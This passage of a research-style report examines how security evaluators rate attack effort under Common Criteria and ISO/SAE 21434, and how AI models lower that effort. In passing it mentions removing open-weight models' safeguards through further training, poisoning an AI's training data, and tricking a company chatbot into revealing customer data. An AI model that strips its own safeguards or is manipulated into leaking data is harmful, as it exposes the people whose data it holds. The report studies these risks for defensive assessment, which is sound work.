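| Strictly confidential knowledge, layman, unlimited access | 11 | 3 |
| Restricted knowledge, proficient attacker, moderate access | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |

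The attack that needs strictly confidential knowledge is harder than the other under ISO/SAE 21434 but easier under HEAVENS, even though both scales put the levels of every factor in the right order. If the points change, two attacks are certain to keep their order only if one dominates the other in Breier and Hou's sense. For all other pairs, the order depends on how many points the table's designers gave each step between levels.

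A defender of the tables can reply that the designers deliberately chose the points as exchange rates. If experts judge that finding an insider is about as hard for an attacker as working for two months, it makes sense to give both 7 points, and adding points then reflects the experts' judgement of what is equally hard. This reply is reasonable, but the exchange rates then need checking, and none of the studies discussed here compares them with the time, money or risk that attacks actually involve.

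The factors also tend to move together, as in ud din and Ahmed's attacks and IPA's examples, where one change lowered three factors at once. This can be correct, because one discovery may reduce all three. But one mistake, such as overlooking a published method, can also skew several scores in the same direction.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the score for each factor has a typical error of 2 points, in the sense of a standard deviation. If the five errors are independent, the typical error of the total is

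√(5 × 2²) ≈ 4.5 points

If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it becomes

√(5 × 2² × (1 + 4 × 0.5)) ≈ 7.7 points

The medium range covers only six whole-number totals, so errors of this size would often put an attack in the wrong band. An attack with a total of 3 is much less likely to be put in the wrong band than one with 13. The exact points therefore matter little for very easy and very hard attacks, but the attacks that evaluators argue about are usually near a boundary.

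### Equal totals, different attackers

The total also hides who could carry out the attack. The two attacks below are invented, but their points come from the car standard:

| Factor | Misusing a secret service procedure | Extracting a key in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Strictly confidential: 11 | Public: 0 |
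| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 14, medium | 14, medium |

A former engineer at the carmaker who knows the procedure and owns a laptop can carry out the attack on the left, but would have to learn a new field and acquire a laboratory to extract the key. A university research group has the skill and equipment to extract the key but doesn't know the secret procedure. The two attacks also call for different protective measures, because stricter document control wouldn't stop the laboratory attack.

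According to Breier and Hou, Schröder and Breier studied attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving and similarly concluded that the attacker's effort can't be expressed as a single value. The study used separate indicators for damage and effort.

Whether this undermines the total depends on the attacker. A rich criminal group could hire the engineer or pay for the laboratory, so the factors are largely interchangeable costs for it, and a single number describes the barrier fairly well. An attacker who can't buy what they lack faces a specific obstacle that the total doesn't show. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the level of every factor beside the total, as CSEC already requires for residual vulnerabilities.

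### Safeguards in certification and in the car industry

Common Criteria has several checks on individual judgement. Groups of experts maintain and revise the specialised tables, and evaluators try the attacks and then correct their estimates. According to Malacario and colleagues, the laboratory carries out the evaluation and a separate certification body issues the certificate. The certification body can therefore challenge a score before anyone relies on it.

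These safeguards catch different errors. A test can reveal that an attack takes less time than expected, but not whether a month should be worth 4 points. A certification body that sees many evaluations can make laboratories more consistent, but it may also spread its own mistaken view to all of them. The safeguards evidently leave room for disagreement, since Malacario and colleagues still call for a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

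The car industry has some similar safeguards. Carmakers take their points from Common Criteria but may change them, so shared worked examples could help keep ratings consistent across companies. *Attack Surface Assessment for Cybersecurity Engineering in the Automotive Domain* (2021) gives feasibility ratings for the parts of a reference vehicle architecture. Two teams could rate the same parts, compare their ratings with the published ones and find out which factors they interpret differently.

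Analysts need testing more when they have only a description of the protective measures. Breier and Hou cite cases where a description would have misled them. One cipher had a check that detects a single altered bit, but a laser typically alters several neighbouring bits, so the check was ineffective. Another design shuffled the order of operations to hide a key, but the shuffling itself leaked information. Breier and Hou therefore propose accepting only reviewable test results as evidence of resistance when a successful attack would have major or severe consequences and would either spread beyond one car or defeat a central security check. This goes further than the standard.

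Work under ISO/SAE 21434 also gets outside review. A position paper by VDA, the German car industry association, lists an organisational audit report, a cybersecurity case and an assessment report among the documents the standard calls for. Röttgermann and colleagues describe their task in such assessments as judging whether a company's method of analysis is adequate. An assessor can approve the method without trying or rescoring a single attack, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator has to do both when a successful attack might decide the verdict.

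## Re-rating an attack when publications, tools or AI change the effort

An attack potential score describes the effort an attack takes on a particular date. Evaluators and certification bodies check the score before they issue the certificate, but the product may stay in use for another ten years while people keep publishing new methods and tools. Attackers can now also readily obtain AI models, and it's less obvious where these belong in the rating table.

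### When a method becomes public

Suppose that to break into a product, an expert needs up to two months and a document that the developer shows only to one team. The attack scores 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for knowledge. Standard equipment and unlimited access add 0, so the total is 20, which is enough for the product to pass at AVA_VAN.4. The expert then gives a conference talk that reveals the method and the secret details. A proficient person can now repeat the attack within a week from public information, so the score drops to 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. Some months later, somebody releases a program that lets anyone who can start it carry out the attack in an afternoon, and the score falls to 0.

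The talk lowered the attack's rating by 16 points (7 for knowledge, 6 for time and 3 for expertise), though the product did not change. The drop is practically permanent, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

Common Criteria (2022) describes the same change from the attacker's side. Readily available information "may substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker", according to the methodology. An evaluator could either lower the attack's score or assume a stronger attacker, but doing both would count the same help twice. The change has to go into the attack's score because the attacker bands are fixed, with a Basic attacker able to manage attacks of up to 9 points. It's easy to count twice with AI, because people tend to say both that attackers have become stronger and that attacks have become easier.

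### An early objection

Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that the ratings lag behind what outsiders can already do, and put the real world two steps ahead of the certification world. He described laboratories as limited by their resources and their staff's expertise, and real-world attackers as experts with unlimited resources.

Ruiz Gualda's most specific complaint was about the limit on public searches at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, where evaluators don't need to know particular conference papers or detailed university theses. He asked whether any knowledge, or any technique such as reverse engineering, should be excluded merely because the buyer chose a low assurance level.

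In IPA's example of the encryption key in a computer's memory, this limit could lead an evaluator at AVA_VAN.2 to stop before reaching the 2008 paper and record a residual vulnerability that the developer doesn't have to fix. The limit doesn't apply to attackers, who could go on to use the paper.

The claim about unlimited resources goes too far, because if it held for every attacker, Common Criteria would need only one band. The limit on reading is also defensible, because a Basic attacker may be unable to turn a research paper into a working attack, and a thorough literature search costs money that the buyer of a low-assurance product has not agreed to pay. But this defence depends on the paper still needing work to become a usable tool. In IPA's example, somebody had already written a working program. An AI model that finds the paper, explains it and drafts the program could do that work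 for many papers that nobody has yet turned into a tool.

Ruiz Gualda limited his objection to products that attackers can get freely, where laboratories struggle to keep up. In restricted environments, access and inside knowledge count for more, so a laboratory should get better results. He wanted evaluators to keep their knowledge up to date with public sources, and the calculation to match the attacks "in the street".

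### Maintaining a certificate under EUCC

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) limits an EUCC certificate to five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. During that time, the certificate holder and the certification body must monitor vulnerability information.

A certificate holder who learns of a potential vulnerability has to analyse its impact and, where applicable, calculate its attack potential. If the vulnerability is residual, the certificate remains valid and the holder keeps monitoring the vulnerability. If attackers of the relevant strength could exploit it, the holder has to propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If the vulnerability is exploitable and cannot be remedied, the product loses its certificate. The certification body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or for up to a year with the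 national authority's permission.

The regulation has a separate procedure, re-assessment, for an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed. The certificate holder can request a new vulnerability assessment to check whether the product resists current attacks. The same laboratory does the work, reusing earlier results that still apply and focusing on the vulnerability analysis. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a product that passes keeps its certificate or gets a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Japan's scheme also re-assesses unchanged products when attacks change, according to IPA's *Assurance Continuity*.

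These rules let laboratories correct an outdated score, but the provisions on review and re-assessment set no interval. The score must be recalculated when a potential vulnerability comes up in a particular product. That suits a published exploit, which usually concerns one flaw. But a better AI model could lower the effort needed to exploit many old residual vulnerabilities in many products at once, without anyone reporting anything new.

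Some of those vulnerabilities may not be on record either, since CSEC requires reports only on those in the next band up. The report on an AVA_VAN.2 product can omit an attack rated 14. If a model lets a layman do the expert's part of that attack, the score falls to 8 and the product no longer resists a Basic attacker.

Long-lived products make the problem harder. Eurosmart (2022), an association of the digital security industry, points out that identity documents are usually valid for ten years, so their suppliers have to renew a five-year certificate several times over the product's life. Renewal updates the rating, but it doesn't change the passports people already carry. O'Donoghue notes that smartcards often can't be updated easily or at all, while connected devices often get regular patches.

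A new score may also differ because the table has changed. Since the 2025 amendment, updated attack potential documents apply to re-assessments that start after they take effect, while evaluations already under way may use the earlier versions. ENISA strongly recommends using the latest endorsed drafts even before they formally apply. The difference between an old total and a new one shows how much easier an attack has become only if both are calculated with the same table.

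### Where an AI model belongs among the factors

An evaluator could treat an AI model as equipment, as a substitute for expertise or as a way to save time. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 list "Agentic AI" (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) as a new topic under time, but include no point value for it.

An AI model can be rated in the same way as IPA's example of a ready-made attack tool. The tool counts as standard equipment, and its effects are reflected in the ratings for time and expertise. Similarly, the evaluator can rate the model as equipment according to how hard it is to obtain, then rate every other factor by what the attacker still needs when using it. This extends the Common Criteria definitions, and none of the schemes described above prescribes it.

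| Factor | What a model might reduce | What the evaluator still has to count |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Reading code, comparing versions, writing programs | Failed attempts, checking answers, waiting for the product to respond |
| Specialist expertise | Choosing and applying specialist techniques | Directing the model and recognising when it is wrong |
| Knowledge of the target | Finding and combining scattered public information | Secrets that the developer has kept |
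| Window of opportunity | Access time, if the work goes faster | Reaching the product without being noticed |
| Equipment | The need to buy or commission an attack program | Getting the model, and any physical tools and samples |

Expertise is the hardest factor to judge, because a sophisticated attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that AI-enabled attacks challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how much risk an actor poses. The evaluator therefore has to judge what the person contributes. Someone who pastes in a request and gets a working attack is a layman, while someone who has to notice and correct the model's errors about the processor is at least proficient. If an attack needed experts in two fields and the model replaces one of them, the level drops from multiple experts to expert, which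 lowers the rating by only 2 points.

Secret design details don't become public knowledge just because a model may be able to work them out by analysing the product. Under IPA's rule, reverse engineering counts as time, and that route earns no points for knowledge of the target. O'Donoghue's slides raise the question of whether reverse engineering should also count as time in software attacks, so that knowledge of the target could be dropped as a factor. If the secret exists only in the developer's files, the attacker still has to get hold of it.

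Counting an AI model as equipment adds points to the attack's rating, which can cancel much of the reduction the model brings in other factors. Suppose a hypothetical attack takes an expert up to two months, with public information, unlimited access and a PC. With a model, a layman can do it in the same time.

| How the attack is done | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
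| Expert without the model | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Layman, model counted as standard | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Basic |
| Layman, model counted as specialised | 7 | 0 | 4 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Layman, model counted as bespoke | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 | Moderate |

Replacing the expert with a layman removes 6 points, but counting the model as specialised equipment adds 4, so the total falls by only 2. An AVA_VAN.2 product would pass with that rating but fail if the model counted as standard equipment. If the model counts as bespoke, the attack is rated harder with it than without it. The evaluator would then keep the 13 points of the expert's attack, because the easiest route determines the rating. If the attack already needs specialised equipment, a model at the same level may add no points.

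A model that anyone can use for a small fee should count as standard equipment because it is readily available. Specialised would be reasonable for a system that takes some effort to assemble, such as a model connected to analysis tools and test machines. A model can even be rated bespoke if its distribution is restricted, since Common Criteria uses that level for such equipment. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a 2026 post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes an example. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations instead of releasing it publicly.

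Such a restriction may not last, because CERT-EU expects open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, to make this kind of capability more widely available. When that happens, the layman's attack in the table falls from 14 points to 7, although neither the product nor the method has changed. CERT-EU also describes further training as a well-established way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If an attack depends on removing them, the evaluator has to include the time and skill this takes, unless somebody has already published a model without the safeguards.

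Some of this argument doesn't arise with ENISA's smartcard table, because it grades equipment mainly by purchase price. An attacker who needs a PC already has points for standard equipment, so a cheap model adds no points. It is less clear how to rate expensive runs, because a usage fee isn't a purchase price. If an evaluator did count the fee, the rating could soon be out of date. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis by roughly a factor of ten. At that rate, an analysis that costs €50,000 with one generation, and so counts as specialised equipment, would cost about €5,000 with the next, below the €10,000 limit for standard equipment.

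Treating the model as saved time produces different results again. Suppose the expert keeps the job but finishes in two weeks with a publicly available model. Under Common Criteria, the attack scores 2 + 6 = 8, almost the same as the layman's 7. In the car standard, the coarser time scale separates the two cases:

| How the attack is done | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, two months, no model | 13, Enhanced-Basic | 23, low feasibility |
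| Layman, two months, public model | 7, Basic | 17, medium feasibility |
| Expert, two weeks, public model | 8, Basic | 10, high feasibility |

A carmaker using ISO/SAE 21434 would rate a model that speeds up experts as a bigger problem than one that lets laymen do an expert's work. Cutting the time from two months to two weeks removes 13 points, while lowering the required expertise from expert to layman removes only 6. A Common Criteria laboratory would rate the two almost the same. Analysts should therefore record what the model did before converting it into points.

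### What evaluators and response teams report

Evaluators have begun to discuss AI as a threat to the certification process. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, the abstract for a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) on 1 October 2026, says that attackers use AI to compare a vulnerable program with its patched version within minutes. The comparison shows them what the developer changed and therefore where to look for vulnerabilities. The abstract concludes that the usual response, issuing a patch, has become less effective.

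The abstract gives no measurements. Cutting a comparison from a week to minutes would save only one point in the general Common Criteria table, because any attack that takes up to a day gets 0 points for time. The smartcard table is more sensitive for repeated attacks, where a cut from just under a week to under an hour saves 4 points for exploitation.

Faster comparison matters more for the period between a patch's release and its installation. CERT-EU puts the typical patching cycle of large organisations at 30 to 60 days. An attacker who needs six weeks to understand a patch is too late to exploit the flaw against customers who install it within 30 days, but one who needs a day has up to 29 days to do so. Under EUCC, if the certification included a patch mechanism, the certificate holder can deploy a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating it.

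CERT.at's *On the cyber-security implications of current LLMs* (2026), an outline from Austria's computer emergency response team, likewise predicts that exploit code will appear very quickly after a disclosure or patch. It adds that models can chain vulnerabilities, so several flaws with low individual severity scores can be serious in combination. This makes O'Donoghue's concern about attacks with several parts more pressing. According to the outline, nobody yet knows whether the growing number of discoveries is a single wave or a lasting increase.

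CERT-EU gives the fullest account of what has changed. Anyone with access to a leading model can now partly automate tasks that used to take years of specialised expertise, such as finding complex attack routes. An AI agent that usually fails can still find more vulnerabilities than a human expert, because it can try thousands of approaches an hour. But models also report vulnerabilities that don't exist and get the severity of others wrong, and running them at scale costs money.

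An attack potential rating should include the time an attacker spends on false results before the first success. CERT-EU argues that attackers face no burden of quality control because they need only one working exploit, but this only spares them from writing a careful report on every false result.

The post also cites an estimate from Google's M-Trends 2026 report that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically begins before a patch exists. This drop is a weak guide to how much AI has lowered the effort. Comparing patched and unpatched code can't explain attacks that precede the patch, and CERT-EU itself says state-linked groups have long run large vulnerability research programmes. The figure also depends on which vulnerabilities attackers choose to exploit, whereas a rating measures how hard a given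 vulnerability is to exploit.

Two of CERT-EU's cases bear more directly on the factors. In the first, its own staff built a set of AI agents from publicly available models, and the agents consistently found exploitable vulnerabilities in real applications. The staff knew about offensive security, AI, incident response and threat intelligence, so the case is better evidence that AI saves time than that it replaces expertise. In the second, FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group using largely AI-generated tools. This suggests that AI replaced expertise, but the group may have picked easy victims, and its success is weak evidence about attacks on products that have passed a demanding evaluation.

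AI could also make the evaluators' scores less reliable. According to the conference abstract, manufacturers who develop with AI are producing more complex products, which human evaluators find hard to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation. If evaluators miss an easy attack, they will rate the product too highly. But they can use models too, and Common Criteria already has them replace their first estimate with what they learn from trying the attack. An evaluator who tries it with a model learns which requirements have fallen, at least for someone with the evaluator's skill.

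### The Graph of Effort

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) rates the effort of using AI for an attack, whereas the methods described so far rate the effort of the attack itself. It divides an attack into four steps: finding a victim, preparing the malicious material, delivering it and triggering it. For each step, the analyst asks up to three yes-or-no questions and stops at the first yes.

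| Question | Score if yes |
|---|---|
| Does a ready-to-use AI tool or model exist for this step? | 0 |
| Does a suitable dataset or training setup exist? | 1 |
| Can the attacker generate training data automatically? | 2 |

Three "no" answers give a score of 3. The vulnerability's overall score is the lowest of the four, so 0 means AI is easy to use in at least one step. Mehra and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions to limit subjective judgement. They avoid asking whether a tool requires expertise, because analysts understand "expertise" differently.

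The worked examples are two published vulnerabilities. The first, a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program, lets an attacker insert database commands. The second lets a user logged in to a network switch crash it with a single command.

| Step | Login page | Network switch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | 2 | 3 |
| Preparing the material | 0 | Skipped |
| Delivering it | 0 | Skipped |
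| Triggering it | Skipped | Skipped |
| Overall score | 0 | 3 |

Taking the lowest score is right when an attacker can choose between routes, as in the car standard's rule for several attack paths. But here an attacker has to complete all four steps, so the hardest one limits the attack. If AI handles the first three steps and can't help with the last, the graph still gives a 0, the same as if AI could carry out the whole attack. Using the highest score would raise the login page's score from 0 to 2.

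Mehra and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that easy use of AI in one step affects the exposure of the whole vulnerability. This is reasonable if the attacker can already do the remaining steps unaided, because help with any step then saves work, but an attacker stuck on the hardest step gains nothing from help with the others. The lowest score shows whether AI can assist at all, and the highest shows whether it can do everything. Mehra and colleagues also let analysts use a weighted average instead, which would show neither.

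The method doesn't distinguish between these two attackers, because it assumes an adversary with unlimited resources, knowledge of the vulnerability and skill in training AI models. This assumption keeps analysts from underestimating an attacker, but it also excludes the people a model might help most, such as the layman in the tables above.

A low score doesn't show that AI makes the attack easier either. In the first example, Mehra and colleagues note that preparing and delivering the material doesn't need AI, yet both steps score 0 because a language model could do them. The switch's score of 3 means that AI is of little use, yet an insider can crash the switch by typing one command.

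The result can also depend on the analyst's judgement about which steps to skip, even though the method is meant to remove subjective judgement. Mehra and colleagues skip the triggering step for the switch because training an AI to enter a command seems unreasonable. If they had treated it like the delivery step of the first example, where a language model could assist with a simple request, both the step and the vulnerability would have scored 0.

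General-purpose models weaken it further. The second and third questions suit attackers who train a separate model for each task. If one public model can help with most steps, the answer to the first question is nearly always yes, and nearly every vulnerability scores 0. Mehra and colleagues say the method needs validation, and propose checking whether vulnerabilities with more available tools, datasets and interfaces are exploited more often through AI.

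### Rating attacks on AI systems

The ISO/IEC 25959 project, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, has a confusingly similar purpose, but there the AI system is the target. An attacker might alter a picture slightly so that the system misreads it, corrupt the data it learns from, or recover private training data from its answers.

ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract by one of the project's editors, says that the project was approved in 2025 with support from eight national standards bodies. Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are developing attack scenarios, including some for language models and AI agents, and want to measure the attack potential each scenario requires. A later project may test these measures on a model product.

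The same AI system can be either the target of an attack or a tool for the attacker. Someone who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer data is attacking an AI system, and ISO/IEC 25959 is meant for rating the effort this takes. If that person used another model to write the questions, that second model is one of the attacker's resources, and its effect belongs in the ratings for time, expertise and equipment.

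## Calculating how much an AI model lowers the effort

An analyst can estimate uplift by rating an attack twice, once without an AI model and once with it, and comparing the two levels for each of the five factors. No published score appears to work this way. The nearest is probably the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which Guru and colleagues developed at Anthropic to rate people who misuse its models. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three signals: how threatening the person is, how much the model helped with the harm they asked for, and what damage followed or could have followed. The total doesn't show whether the model saved time, replaced skill or did something else.

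*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares attackers with and without AI more directly. It first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each part of that risk, such as the chance that a tactic succeeds or the damage from a successful attack. These estimates measure probabilities and losses rather than the effort that the five factors describe.

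The procedure below is therefore new. It borrows rules from Common Criteria, ENISA's documents and ISO/SAE 21434, but none of these sources prescribes it and nobody has tested it. The analyst sets an outcome and a baseline, lists the steps, rates each step twice, separates inventing the attack from repeating it, combines the steps, and reports the change in every factor.

### Fixing the outcome and the baseline

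The outcome should be something that either happens or doesn't, such as reading a protected record on a particular product. "Learning how to attack the product" is too vague, since a persuasive but wrong explanation might count. A narrow outcome is easier to rate, but a broad one, such as getting the record by any means, also covers attackers who switch to another route. Either works if the ratings with and without the model use the same one. When they don't, the list of steps with the model is often too short, because it stops at a plausible answer and omits testing the attack and reaching the target.

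Uplift can reasonably be measured against several baselines. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software. An analyst could also include older AI models. Suppose a task scores 12 points with search engines and ordinary software, 10 once last year's models are available, and 8 with a new model. The new model lowers the score by 2 points compared with last year's models and by 4 compared with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the 2-point figure. But if developers only compare each model with its predecessor, five releases could each lower the score by 2 points without anyone reporting the total reduction of 10.

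If the baseline is too weak, the calculation usually shows a large gain from the model at a step where a web search would have helped just as much. The analyst can check for this by rating that step again with the baseline tools available.

The analyst also has to specify the attacker. In Common Criteria, a security target can describe the assumed attackers factor by factor, for example as experts with specialised equipment, instead of naming an attack potential band. An estimate of AI uplift can describe attackers the same way. Without this description, a model that helps only novices may seem to add nothing, because experts could already do the task.

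*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold specifies the outcome (reliably producing and deploying a weapon), the actor (someone who isn't a subject expert) and the baseline (other public research or tools). But it requires "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material, and the assessment marks it down for this. The amount could be stated as a change in named levels, such as a drop in the required expertise from expert to proficient.

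### Listing and rating the steps

An assessment only needs to name each step by its function, such as finding a weakness, building a working attack, or reaching the target. The ratings are based on the level of skill or equipment each step requires and can be published without the attack instructions. Readers can't check these ratings themselves, so independent reviewers would need access to the details.

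The steps should be small enough to separate what the model can do from what it can't. If raters keep answering "partly", they are probably treating two steps as one. They should rate each step assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, because exploiting one can make another easier to exploit.

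Applying the same reduction in effort to every step of an attack would be a mistake. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. In 69% of them, people had used the models to develop capabilities, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used them to move from one compromised machine to others. These figures show where people sought help but provide little evidence of how much help they got. Anthropic also chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail. Still, the figures make an equal reduction at every step look unlikely.

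The following ratings are invented and use the Common Criteria points. The model is publicly available, so it counts as standard equipment, and the attack needs only public information. The five numbers are the points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | 27 days, expert: 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 5 days, proficient: 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
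| Build a working attack | 12 days, expert, specialised equipment: 2 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 12 | 6 days, proficient, specialised equipment: 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8 |
| Reach the target and run the attack | Half a day, proficient, moderate access: 0 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7 | No change: 7 |

If the same person rates both columns, most of their strictness or leniency cancels out, but they also know which column is supposed to be lower. Using separate raters avoids this problem but adds more random disagreement. Either way, a step like the third is a useful check. If raters score it lower with the model but can't explain how the model improves access or replaces skill there, the other reductions they report are doubtful too.

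### Inventing the attack and repeating it

The first two steps belong to identification, because a second attacker who receives the finished attack doesn't have to repeat them. That attacker only has to carry out the third step, which scores 7 with or without the model. In this example, the model therefore helps whoever invents the attack but not the people who copy it.

If the finished attack were already public, it would be part of the baseline, and the model would save nobody any effort on this route. An analyst who mixes the two phases is likely to credit the model with saving a follower weeks of work that the follower never had to do.

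A model could also help only followers, for instance by explaining a published procedure to someone who can't understand it. If a layman could then carry out the third step, the follower's score would fall from 7 to 4 and the inventor's might not change.

### Combining the steps

The choice of rule for combining the steps can more than double the estimated uplift:

| Rule | Without the model | With the model | Reduction |
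|---|---|---|---|
| Use the total of the hardest step | 12, Enhanced-Basic | 8, Basic | 4 |
| Take the highest level of each factor | 18, Moderate | 12, Enhanced-Basic | 6 |
| Add the time, take the highest level of the other factors | 21, High | 13, Enhanced-Basic | 8 |
| Add all the points | 29, Beyond High | 19, Moderate | 10 |

The third rule, which ENISA uses for devices with security boxes, is the best default, as it was for the headlamp attack. The analyst should add up the days before looking up the points. Here the attack takes 39.5 days without the model, which is worth 7 points, and 11.5 days with it, which is worth 2. The analyst can quickly test a rule by splitting one step into two without changing the work; if the total changes, the rule counts something twice.

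If separate steps of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, the equipment counts as bespoke under Common Criteria, much as experts in different fields count as multiple experts. A model that makes one of two specialised test benches unnecessary can therefore lower the equipment rating from bespoke (7) to specialised (4), even though the remaining bench is no easier to get.

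After combining the steps, the analyst has to compare routes. If the model lowers one route's score from 21 to 13, but the attacker already had another route that scored 11, the easiest route scores 11 with or without the model. The reduction therefore makes no difference to that attacker.

### The same reduction in two attacks

Two more hypothetical attacks show what a reader can and can't infer from a reduction in points. In both, the model cuts the time from two weeks to one and lets a proficient person do an expert's work.

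| Factor | First attack, without → with | Second attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 → 3 | 6 → 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 → 0 | Public: 0 → 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 → 0 | Difficult: 10 → 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 → 4 | Bespoke: 7 → 7 |
| Total | 12 → 8 | 25 → 21 |

The model lowers both totals by 4 points, which moves both attacks down a band under Common Criteria. A product vulnerable to the first attack would pass at AVA_VAN.2 without the model but fail at every level with it. A product vulnerable to the second would pass at AVA_VAN.5 without the model but fail at that level with it.

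ISO/SAE 21434 gives two answers for the first attack, depending on where the points come from:

| Scale | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria points and bands | 12, Enhanced-Basic → 8, Basic | 25, Beyond High → 21, High |
| Common Criteria points, car standard's feasibility levels | 12, high → 8, high | 25, very low → 21, low |
| Car standard's own points and levels | 14, medium → 8, high | 27, very low → 21, low |

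If the analyst keeps the Common Criteria points for time, the first attack rates as high feasibility with or without the model. But the example values that Breier and Hou print from the car standard have no step at two weeks, so anything over a week and up to a month gets 4 points. With these values, the attack starts at 14 points, just inside the medium range. The model then raises its feasibility by one level, so the choice of time scale alone determines whether the rating changes.

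In HEAVENS, the automotive method that leaves out time, the score falls from 3 to 2 for the first attack and from 7 to 6 for the second. The same help therefore lowers the score by 4 points, 6 points or 1 point.

Some statements hold on all these scales. The most useful is that the model replaces an expert with a proficient person and saves a week, because this description doesn't use points. The attack with the model also needs less of two factors and no more of any other, so it dominates the attack without the model in Breier and Hou's sense. Any feasibility rating that never rises when a requirement becomes harder will therefore rate the attack with the model as at least as easy. This no longer follows if the model itself counts as specialised equipment in an attack that otherwise needs only standard equipment, because the equipment requirement then rises while the other two fall.

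The two reductions also stay equal on any scale that adds up separate points for each factor, because the same levels change in both attacks. The size of the reduction depends on the scale, and so does whether the attack moves to another band.

Ratios of points are even worse. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a person's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. This ratio makes sense for a measure with a natural zero, such as the number of tasks completed. But dividing the points would give 12 / 8 = 1.5 for the first attack and 25 / 21 ≈ 1.2 for the second, although the model gives the same help with both.

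### Reporting the uncertainty

The result for the first attack depends mostly on expertise. If the person using the model still has to be an expert, the total with the model is 11 and the attack stays in the Enhanced-Basic band. If the model replaces the expert but saves no time, the total is 9 and the band changes. The result might therefore be given as "8 to 11 points, depending on whether a proficient person can recognise the model's mistakes".

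When asked for their reasons, experts do distinguish between saving an attacker time and adding to the attacker's skills. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts gave percentage estimates for a series of tasks. One expected a small saving in preparation time but no improvement in the skills the attacker probably already had. That expert estimated 30%, later revised to 28%, but the distinction can't be recovered from either number. On the five factors, this opinion would lower the rating for time and leave the rating for expertise unchanged.

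Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend coarse bands and written assumptions where data are scarce, because exact probabilities would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Effort ratings need the same caution, so the analyst should give the level of every factor in both ratings, the range for any doubtful factor, and the reason for each change. In ud din and Ahmed's comparison, such a breakdown showed that knowledge accounted for only 7 of the 13 points credited to it.

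### When one requirement still blocks the attack

The second attack keeps 17 of its 21 points for access and equipment, so the model's help is useless to anyone who lacks them. Consider an attacker who is proficient, has a month, can get specialised equipment and has moderate access:

| Attack | Requirements the attacker can't meet without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Expertise | None |
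| Second | Expertise, access, equipment | Access, equipment |

The same 4 points make the first attack, but not the second, possible for this person. Analysts should therefore list the unmet requirements beside the total. Attackers can sometimes meet a listed requirement by substituting one resource for another, for example by hiring someone with the right access. Analysts should rate any such substitute as a separate route.

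Saving time does not remove every obstacle. If regular patrols make the second attack impossible, Common Criteria gives it no total, however much time the model saves. ISO/SAE 21434 still gives it 10 points for access, so the time saved would raise its rating from very low to low feasibility. An analyst using ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has to mark such an attack as blocked, or the lower total will look like a new danger.

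Guru and colleagues faced a similar choice when they designed ARiES. Multiplying the signals would have made the score zero whenever any signal was zero, which suits a prediction, because an attack with a missing ingredient fails. They added the signals instead so that the score would show partial help, for example when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. They accepted that the score therefore doesn't predict success. Adding effort points also shows partial help but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

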